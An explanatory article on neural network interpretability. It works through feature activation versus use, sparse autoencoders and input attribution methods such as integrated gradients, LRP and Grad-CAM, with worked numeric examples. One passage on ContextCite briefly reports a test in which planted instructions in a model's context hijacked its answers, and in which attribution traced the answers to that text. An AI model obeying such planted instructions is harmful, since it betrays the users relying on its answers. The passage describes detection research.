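# Which input positions and which learned features a model's prediction depends on

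## What is the difference between an active feature and a used one?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a class label or a next word. The layers compute thousands of intermediate quantities, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a curved edge, fur, or a mention of a bridge. Researchers call such a quantity a feature, and its value on a given input its activation. A feature is active when its activation is well away from zero, and it is used when changing it would change the output.

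An image classifier may have a feature that responds to a photographer's watermark. Activity in that feature does not show whether the classifier's label depends on the watermark or on the object in the picture. Anyone who wants to run the classifier on pictures without watermarks needs to know which.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that much of the field applies it to any meaningful information that one can extract from a model's activations. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, makes a useful distinction between a feature, which is a number inside the network, and a concept, which is a quality of the input. For example, grass is a concept, and a number that rises when there is grass in the picture is a feature.

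### From positions to logits

An image classifier's input is a grid of pixels, and a position is a place in that grid. A convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the place in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel. Each cell is the activation of one neuron, meaning one detector at one place. The next layer runs its own detectors over this cube, so later cells depend on larger areas of the image and respond to more complex patterns. In GoogLeNet, the classifier the article examines, early layers respond to edges and later ones to object parts such as floppy ears. A typical classifier then averages each channel of the last cube over all positions and computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Some newer classifiers, called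 vision transformers, instead cut the image into patches and carry one vector of activations per patch.

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A position is a place in that sequence. The model gives each token a vector, and every layer adds to it; the running total is called the residual stream. Attention blocks carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary.

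Both kinds of model turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 8 leaves every probability unchanged. The difference between two logits also equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, and *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as its reason for working with logit differences. The margin is the difference between one class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

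### Neurons, directions and latents

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, which makes it the easiest feature to pick out. But it is often a poor feature, because one concept may spread over several neurons and one neuron may respond to several concepts, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao et al., 2025) points out. A direction is more general because it gives every neuron in the layer a weight. Its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Much current work rests on the hypothesis, set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), that networks represent concepts as directions. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a layer could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

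A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. Write x for the activation vector at one position. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i, that is, for each entry in the SAE's dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum:

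x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and b is another learned offset. The rebuilt vector never matches exactly, and the remainder e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training lowers the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises a bad reconstruction. The other term penalises latent activity with strength λ, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

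Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in the error term, which no latent describes, so even a complete list of the active latents may omit something the model uses.

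The equations also show why a latent can be active without being used. The encoder weights wᵢ determine when a latent is active, but the latent influences later layers only through its decoder direction dᵢ. Reading the texts on which a latent fires therefore gives evidence only about the encoder. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues set out to show, for each feature, both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that altering the feature produces the relevant behaviour. A latent's influence can also be hard to guess from the text. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a latent can affect which positions later attention draws on without corresponding to any recognisable token in the input or the output.

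### Five properties, one example

Suppose a classifier chooses between "zebra" and "horse", and its last layer has three features, which respond to grass, hooves and stripes. Its input is a photograph of a distant zebra in a meadow. Each logit is the sum, over the three features, of activation times weight. This gives 11 for zebra and 8 for horse, a margin of 3.

| | Grass | Hooves | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
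| Activation | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight to zebra | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight to horse | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to zebra logit | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Contribution to horse logit | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Logits after removal (zebra, horse) | 11, 8 | 3, 0 | 8, 8 |
| Margin after removal | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Grass has by far the highest **activation** and stripes the lowest, but this isn't a reliable ranking of importance because the scale of activations is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the stripes activation by 20 and dividing its weights by 20 would make stripes the most active feature without changing the classifier's logits. *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019) adopts as a "natural assumption" that a label depends on highly activated features. However, it also reports that channels in CaffeNet, an early image classifier, have quite different ranges of activation, which makes raw sizes hard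 to compare.

**Information about the answer** is a property of a feature over many inputs. If every zebra in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every horse on sand, the grass feature alone is enough to tell the two apart. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would score perfectly with it, even though the model's own weights on grass are still zero.

A real language model gives a similar result. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked latents of Gemma-2-9B by how closely their activations were associated with the model's output across ordinary prompts. They then removed latents one at a time on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, although it altered the activations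 four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked latent did. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer on this prompt. The researchers picked this example after their main analysis, so it shows that the ranking can mislead but doesn't show how often.

**Sensitivity** is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature increases slightly. The gradient of the margin is 0 for grass and hooves and 3 for stripes. On a photograph of a plain brown horse, the stripes activation would be 0 but the gradient would still be 3. A feature can therefore have a nonzero gradient even when it is absent from the picture.

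**Contribution** combines the two by assigning the feature a share of the model's actual output. A common rule multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation, or by the activation minus a baseline. With a baseline of zero, hooves contributes 8 to each logit and nothing to the margin, and stripes contributes the whole margin of 3. Unlike ReLU activations, contributions can be negative. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a highly active unit can inhibit the output. They also computed contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in ResNet-50, another image classifier, and found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer they examined.

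**The intervention effect** is the change in the output when someone alters the feature and reruns the rest of the network. Removing grass has no effect. Removing hooves lowers both logits by 8 and leaves the margin at 3. Removing stripes brings the margin to 0, and with only two classes the probability of "zebra" drops from about 95% to 50%. The prediction therefore depends on stripes, even though it is the least active feature. The operation is much the same for an SAE latent. Stevens and colleagues change the latent's value, decode, and add the reconstruction error back, so that the new vector differs from the old one only along that latent's decoder direction.

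In this example, the intervention effect is the contribution with its sign reversed, because the logits are weighted sums. This may not hold in deeper networks. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses one reason, saturation. Suppose a hidden unit equals twice the input, and the output equals the unit's value but is capped at 1. With an input of 1, the unit is 2 and the output is 1. Changing the unit slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times activation. But setting the unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

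Dhamdhere and colleagues also measured how well several scores agree with the effect of removing a filter (channel) from a GoogLeNet-type classifier. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten top-scoring filters and compared each score with the drop in the predicted class's logit after removing the filter. The correlation with that drop was 0.07 for activation and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They note that this test somewhat favors the gradient, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Among the top ten filters, activation is almost no guide to which ones matter, though it could still help distinguish active filters from silent ones.

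### Used for which output, on which input, against what baseline?

Whether the classifier uses the hooves feature depends on which output we are asking about. Hooves matters more to the zebra logit than anything else does, but it has no effect on the choice between zebra and horse. It can still affect the choice between zebra and another class. Suppose there is also a class "fence" with a logit of 5 that comes from other features. Removing hooves leaves zebra at 3, horse at 0 and fence at 5, so the classifier changes its label from zebra to fence.

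An input's measured contribution also depends on whether it is measured on the score or the probability. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), two inputs are added to give a score, and a sigmoid function converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the active input contributes 100 to the score and 0.5 to the probability. If both are 100, each still contributes 100 to the score but only 0.25 to the probability, because they share an increase that cannot exceed 0.5.

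Whether a model uses an active feature also depends on the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examines four filters of an image classifier that all respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", a filter for keyboard layouts counted against it, and filter 446 received no relevance despite being active. On pictures of laptops, the signs were nearly the opposite. Filter 446 is highly relevant to another class, "typewriter keyboard".

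The effect of removing a feature also depends on the baseline, which is the value that replaces it. Above, "removing" stripes meant setting it to 0. If its average over many photographs is 0.2 and we use that instead, the margin falls only to 0.6 and "zebra" still wins. If the average is 1, nothing changes. All these results are correct, but setting stripes to 0 measures what it adds compared with no stripes at all, while using the average measures what it adds compared with a usual amount. A checkable claim of use therefore includes the baseline, for example "on this photograph, setting the stripes feature from 1 to 0 lowers the zebra–horse margin from 3 to 0."

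### Three links

Tracing a prediction means following up to three links. The first runs from input positions to the output and identifies which pixels or tokens the prediction depends on. The second runs from input positions to a feature and identifies which part of the input made the feature active. The third runs from a feature to the output. Melander and colleagues use terms from neuroscience for the two links that involve a feature. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output.

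Evidence about one link between positions, features and the output does not establish the others. Achtibat and colleagues show a heat map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, in which the head is the most relevant region. The heat map shows which positions matter to the output, but not whether the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe made the difference. In the zebra photograph, the meadow pixels strongly activate the grass feature, but that feature affects neither logit.

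## Which input positions does a prediction depend on?

The most direct way to find out whether a position matters is to remove it and run the model again. For images this technique goes by the name of occlusion, and for text researchers more often call it leave-one-out. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define the score of position i as

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

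Here f is the output we care about, such as a logit or a margin. Computing f without i again requires a baseline. You et al. set a pixel to zero in images, and in text they mask a token so that no information flows from it to the rest of the text.

Occlusion scores depend only on the function that the model computes, so two networks that give the same output on every input get the same scores, even if their layers differ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and several faster methods lack it. Occlusion needs one extra run of the model per position. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 50,000 runs, so people usually cover whole patches instead of single pixels.

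Removing one position at a time can also mislead. If a text contains the same fact twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so both copies score zero even though the answer depends on having one of them. When positions act jointly, the scores can instead add up to more than the output. You et al. give the example of y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so each input scores 24 and the scores add up to 72. An occlusion score measures the effect of removing one position while keeping all the others, so it isn't a share of the output.

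### Gradients

One backward pass through a network yields the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ for every position at once. Multiplying by the input value gives gradient times input, the same rule as for features:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this again equals the effect of removing an input by setting it to zero. But in deep networks, gradients can vary erratically from one pixel to the next. As a result, pixel-level maps often look like white noise and hardly differ between classes, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

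The other trouble is saturation, which the capped unit in the previous section illustrated for a hidden feature. For an input, Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only possible cause. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that gradient times input is also 0.

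Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all positions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

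The attributions depend a good deal on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector for text models, and they advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel therefore gets no attribution, even if it lies in a zebra's stripe and the classifier relies on it.

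### Shapley values

There are many routes from the baseline to the input besides the straight line. One could switch positions from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, and credit each position with the change in the output when its turn comes. The credit then depends on the order. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs and gains, average over all n! possible orders of the n positions:

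φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [f(positions before i, and i) − f(positions before i)]

All other positions stay at their baseline values. These scores are also complete, but they can differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns it the full score of 1. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 until both inputs are in place, so the input added last receives the full score. Each input is last in half the orders, so each averages 1/2.

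The following table applies four rules to the three functions discussed so far, with a baseline of zero throughout.

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1, 1 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1, 0 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1, 0 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½, ½ | 8, 8, 8 |

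All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The rules agree on linear functions but differ when inputs interact or the output flattens, and more measurements on the model would not settle which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other for the minimum "somewhat subjective", so the choice depends on the question. Removing a region shows whether the label would change without it, but getting shares that add up to the output requires integrated gradients or Shapley values.

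Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 positions and 10,000! possible orders, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Practical versions therefore use sampling. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested one of these, KernelSHAP, on a vision transformer but left it out for large language models because of the computation required. Shapley values also require running the model on mixtures of input and baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

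### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be what unit i adds to unit j in the next layer, and let zⱼ be the sum of all such terms arriving at j. Each unit j then passes its relevance Rⱼ back in proportion to those terms:

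Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose unit j receives 6 from one unit and −2 from another, so that zⱼ is 4. If j has a relevance of 8, the first unit gets 12 and the second −4. The total is still 8, and this conservation from layer to layer is the central idea of LRP. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the shares become very large. With 6 and −5.9, for example, the first unit would receive 60 times the relevance of j. Implementations therefore add a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. A layer's offsets count as one more input and absorb part of the relevance. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged because it has only one input.

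LRP starts from a different idea but is close to gradient times input. Draelos and Carin cite the result that LRP with the ε rule equals gradient times input if the gradient of each nonlinearity is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, that ratio is the same as the gradient, 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So in an ordinary ReLU network with negligible ε, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. LRP differs in its special rules, such as the γ rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive terms, and in how it treats operations other than ReLU.

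### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Many convolutional classifiers allow an exact account of the logit by position, because very little happens after their last convolutional layer. Write A_f(p) for the activation of channel f at position p, with N positions in all. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the channel averages, we can swap the order of the two sums (leaving out the constant offset):

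logit = Σ_f w_f · (1/N) Σ_p A_f(p) = Σ_p [(1/N) Σ_f w_f A_f(p)]

The term in square brackets is the contribution of position p. Class activation mapping (CAM) displays these terms as a heat map, usually without the constant 1/N.

For example, a map might have 2 by 2 positions and two channels. The activation is 4 at the top left in channel 1, 2 at the bottom right in channel 2, and zero everywhere else.

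| | Top left | Bottom right | Average over 4 positions | Weight | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The logit is 2, of which the bottom right contributes 1.5 and the top left only 0.5, even though the top left is twice as active. A picture of raw activations would therefore highlight the wrong corner. Subtracting the CAM map for "horse" from the one for "zebra" gives the map for the margin between the two classes. Regions that raise both logits equally, such as the hooves, cancel out.

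CAM's map is exact for the cells of the last layer but approximate for pixels, because each cell depends on a sizeable area of the image and CAM stretches the small map to the image's size. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve the spatial layout.

CAM needs a network that ends in averaging and a single linear layer. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks by using gradients in place of the weights. It averages the gradient of the logit s over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then forms the weighted sum:

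α_f = (1/N) Σ_p ∂s/∂A_f(p)

map(p) = Σ_f α_f A_f(p)

A final ReLU usually removes the negative values, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. In the 2 by 2 example, the gradient at every position is 0.5/4 = 0.125 for channel 1 and 0.75 for channel 2. The map is 0.5 at the top left and 1.5 at the bottom right, the same as the true contributions. Grad-CAM and CAM agree for networks of this kind, which include standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets.

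Grad-CAM's map can differ from the cells' actual contributions to the logit when the last linear layer has a separate weight for every cell. Suppose a 2×2 grid with one channel has an activation of 4 at both the top left and the bottom right, and the weights are 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The logit is 8, and all of it comes from the bottom right. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and gives both corners a value of 2, so it highlights the top left even though the model multiplied that activation by zero. If the top-left weight were −1, the average would still be positive (0.25), and Grad-CAM would highlight a corner that lowered the class's logit.

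HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell:

map(p) = Σ_f ∂s/∂A_f(p) · A_f(p)

This gives 0 and 8 in the example. It is gradient times input, with the last convolutional layer's output in place of the input. Since only a linear layer follows, the gradients are that layer's weights and the map is a true decomposition of the logit. If nonlinear layers also follow, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to show what the model used, and saturation is a problem again. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) lists Grad-CAM among the methods that can give zero to something that changed the output.

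To test how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging layer on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 crowd workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map often looked more convincing. On chest scans, when a model predicted two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor relying on Grad-CAM would have wrongly concluded that the model had used the wrong organ.

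### Why attention weights are not enough

Transformers seem to offer a shortcut. At each position, an attention head computes a weight aᵢ for every position i that it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors vᵢ, which carry the content from those positions:

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The importance of position i depends on the size of vᵢ as well as on aᵢ. Suppose two positions have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their values on one coordinate are 0.1 and 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to that coordinate, so the position with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much.

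Attention weights also don't depend on which output we ask about. A vision transformer has the same attention maps for a photograph whether we ask about "zebra" or "horse". Attention is also only one part of the computation, alongside the feed-forward blocks. By the later layers, the vector at a position already contains information from many other positions. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it still leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks. You et al. compared rollout scores with leave-one-out scores in BERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews, and found a correlation of 0.08 on one set of reviews and 0.04 on another.

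The dispute over attention dates from 2019. According to You and colleagues, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* challenged the idea that attention weights are faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter then clarified when the weights can be informative. These positions are compatible, because a weight may correlate with what the model uses, in some heads and some models, without being a measure of it. The experiments on text described below bear on the practical question of whether one can tell in advance which heads to trust.

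### Carrying relevance through attention

AttnLRP keeps the LRP scheme and adds rules for the operations that make transformers awkward. At the weighted sum, each term aᵢvᵢ first receives relevance in proportion to its size. The rule then splits this equally between the weight and the value. In the example above, if the output coordinate of 0.59 has a relevance of 0.59, the second term gets 0.5, of which 0.25 goes to the attention weight and 0.25 to the value. Relevance that reaches the weights continues through the softmax to the raw attention scores sᵢ:

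R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

The subtraction accounts for the fact that raising one score increases its own weight and lowers the others. Relevance then flows from the scores to the vectors that the head compared to produce them. The last addition handles normalisation layers, which rescale each vector. A straightforward linear approximation would lose about 99% of the relevance there, so AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged.

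An older variant, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all relevance to the values. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra path through the weights is an improvement. Achtibat and colleagues tested methods by replacing tokens in order of their scores and tracking how the prediction changed. A higher result means the method better separates important from unimportant tokens. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP reached 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. Attention rollout got −3.49, well below the result for random scores. On a vision transformer, however, most of the gain came from the γ rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the same rule reached 6.19.

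You and colleagues measured agreement with leave-one-out instead, and the older variant did better. On the first set of film reviews, its correlation was 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the second, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The researchers trace part of the problem to the softmax rule. When the raw scores are large but similar, attention is spread evenly and its gradient carries little information, even though removing one of the inputs could have a large effect.

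They also show that the rule for products breaks implementation invariance. A network can compute x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). If the output has a score of 24 and the rule splits scores equally at each product, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 in the first form and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. Both forms compute the same function, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in what the output depends on. The effect also appears in small trained networks. You et al. built two attention models without softmax that computed the same function in a different order, and AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave both models identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone doesn't make scores match the effects of removing inputs.

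All of this evidence against AttnLRP comes from BERT and toy networks, and leave-one-out can miss duplicated information, as described above. It is therefore too early to call CP-LRP the better method for large language models. The two studies do establish that the ranking of the variants depends on how they are evaluated.

The name LRP also covers other variants. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* says that existing versions ignore positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence, and so lose some of the relevance they are supposed to conserve.

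### Tracing a statement to sentences

For a long text, scores for single tokens are often too fine to be useful. Someone who asks a language model about an article will want to know which sentences led to a given statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from the sentences that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, that sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the article supports it. If the model relied on what it learned in training, no sentence should score highly.

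ContextCite estimates causes by removing many sentences at once. It works in these steps:

1. Split the context into sentences and draw a random subset, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Run the model on the reduced context and record the probability p of the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the old one is.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
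4. After a few dozen such runs, fit a linear regression that predicts this value from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The regression is a LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, which is also why the method needs so few runs. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

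Random subsets also help when the input repeats a fact. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the answer. The answer is then always probable when the first sentence is present, and probable half the time when it is absent, because the second is present in half of those subsets. An ordinary regression therefore gives each sentence half of the total effect, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero. However, a sum of separate weights cannot represent the fact that the second copy adds nothing to the first.

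Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed the alternatives throughout. They also tested prompt injection, in which they planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer. When the attack worked, the planted text was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time.

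One alternative in that comparison, the average attention weight over all heads and layers, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. This is a problem for both sides of the attention dispute, because testing only Llama-3-8B would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only Phi-3-mini.

A likely reason is that averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of a football match and answers a question about the shortest field goal. One head puts high weight on the three distances that appear in the answer, while two others focus on seemingly unrelated passages. Their method, AT2, gives every head h its own coefficient θ_h and scores a passage s by

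score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · (attention of head h to s)

The method learns its coefficients once per model, by fitting them to the effects of random removals on a set of training examples. Scoring a new answer then requires no removals. In the reported results, it is several times faster than methods that repeat the removals for every example, and performs about as well. So attention weights do contain much of the information about which positions matter, but removal experiments were needed to find out which heads are informative.

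### Methods in current use

Occlusion, gradients, LRP and CAM are at least a decade old, and integrated gradients dates from 2017. Recent work mostly combines or adapts these methods, and the preferred one depends on the kind of model.

Methods for attributing text are judged against the effect of removing sources, and researchers compete to estimate that effect with less computation. Besides AT2, *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by using a smaller proxy model to discard most of the sources before the runs that need the most computation. The AT2 paper also applies its method to the reasoning that some models write before they answer, treating parts of the reasoning as sources for the conclusion. For token-level maps inside transformers, variants of LRP have become common because they need only about one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) follows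 AttnLRP but computes it as the input times a modified gradient, then averages the size of the result over many inputs to see which variables a forecasting model relies on. Applying LRP to a new architecture used to require writing rules for its layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP over the graph of elementary operations that software libraries already record to compute gradients.

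Researchers still use CAM-type maps for convolutional networks. For example, *Through the Static* (2025) applies HiResCAM to a classifier that detects malware from images of its code. Papers now compare other methods against integrated gradients more often than they recommend it, at least for transformers, where it did poorly in both of the LRP studies above.

Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, observed that different attribution methods give markedly different results for the same prediction, and that the tests of their quality also conflict. A heat map is therefore hard to interpret without the name of its rule, its baseline and the output it refers to.

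*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) describes TransMM as a leading method for vision transformers. TransMM multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, which makes the map specific to a class. Šula's version also uses learned features. For each image patch, it multiplies the activations of sparse autoencoder latents by their gradients and uses the result to strengthen or weaken the attention to that patch. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, this improved faithfulness over TransMM by 1.8% to 43%, depending on the dataset and the measure. Using only the activations or only the gradients was not enough.

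## Which part of the input made an internal feature active?

Researchers usually describe a learned feature by looking at where it is active. In a convolutional network, one channel's activations form a small map, perhaps 13 by 13 cells, which researchers enlarge and lay over the image. For an SAE on a vision transformer, they colour each patch by the latent's activation, and for a language model they highlight tokens. They then collect the images or texts with the highest activations and try to name what the highlighted parts have in common.

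### Enlarging the activation map

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this practice into a measurement. They assembled a large set of images in which most pixels carried labels for objects, parts, materials and colours. They then compared every channel of a network with 1,197 labelled concepts:

1. Run the network on all the images and collect the channel's activation maps.
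2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by interpolating between cells. Each cell's value goes at the centre of the image area that can affect it.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map is above the threshold.
5. Count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).

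A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low bar. Suppose a channel marks 10,000 pixels, zebras cover 5,000, and the two overlap on 600. The IoU is 600/14,400, or about 0.042, so the channel counts as a "zebra detector" even though 94% of the pixels it marks are outside the zebras. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. Their human raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

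*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used the method to match the 512 channels of a scene classifier's last convolutional layer to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the network's training labels named only scenes.

Work on SAEs still uses the same approach. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each latent, they collect the images that activate it most and treat its activations over the 14 by 14 grid of image patches as a "soft segmentation mask". One latent was active on the hen in two quite different photographs.

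An activation map shows where in a layer the feature is active. Reading it as a map of the input photograph assumes that each cell's activation depends mainly on the corresponding part of the photograph.

### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, this assumption is roughly right. A cell's theoretical receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3 by 3 detectors that move one pixel at a time, each layer adds two pixels to the field's width, so after 20 layers the field is 41 pixels wide.

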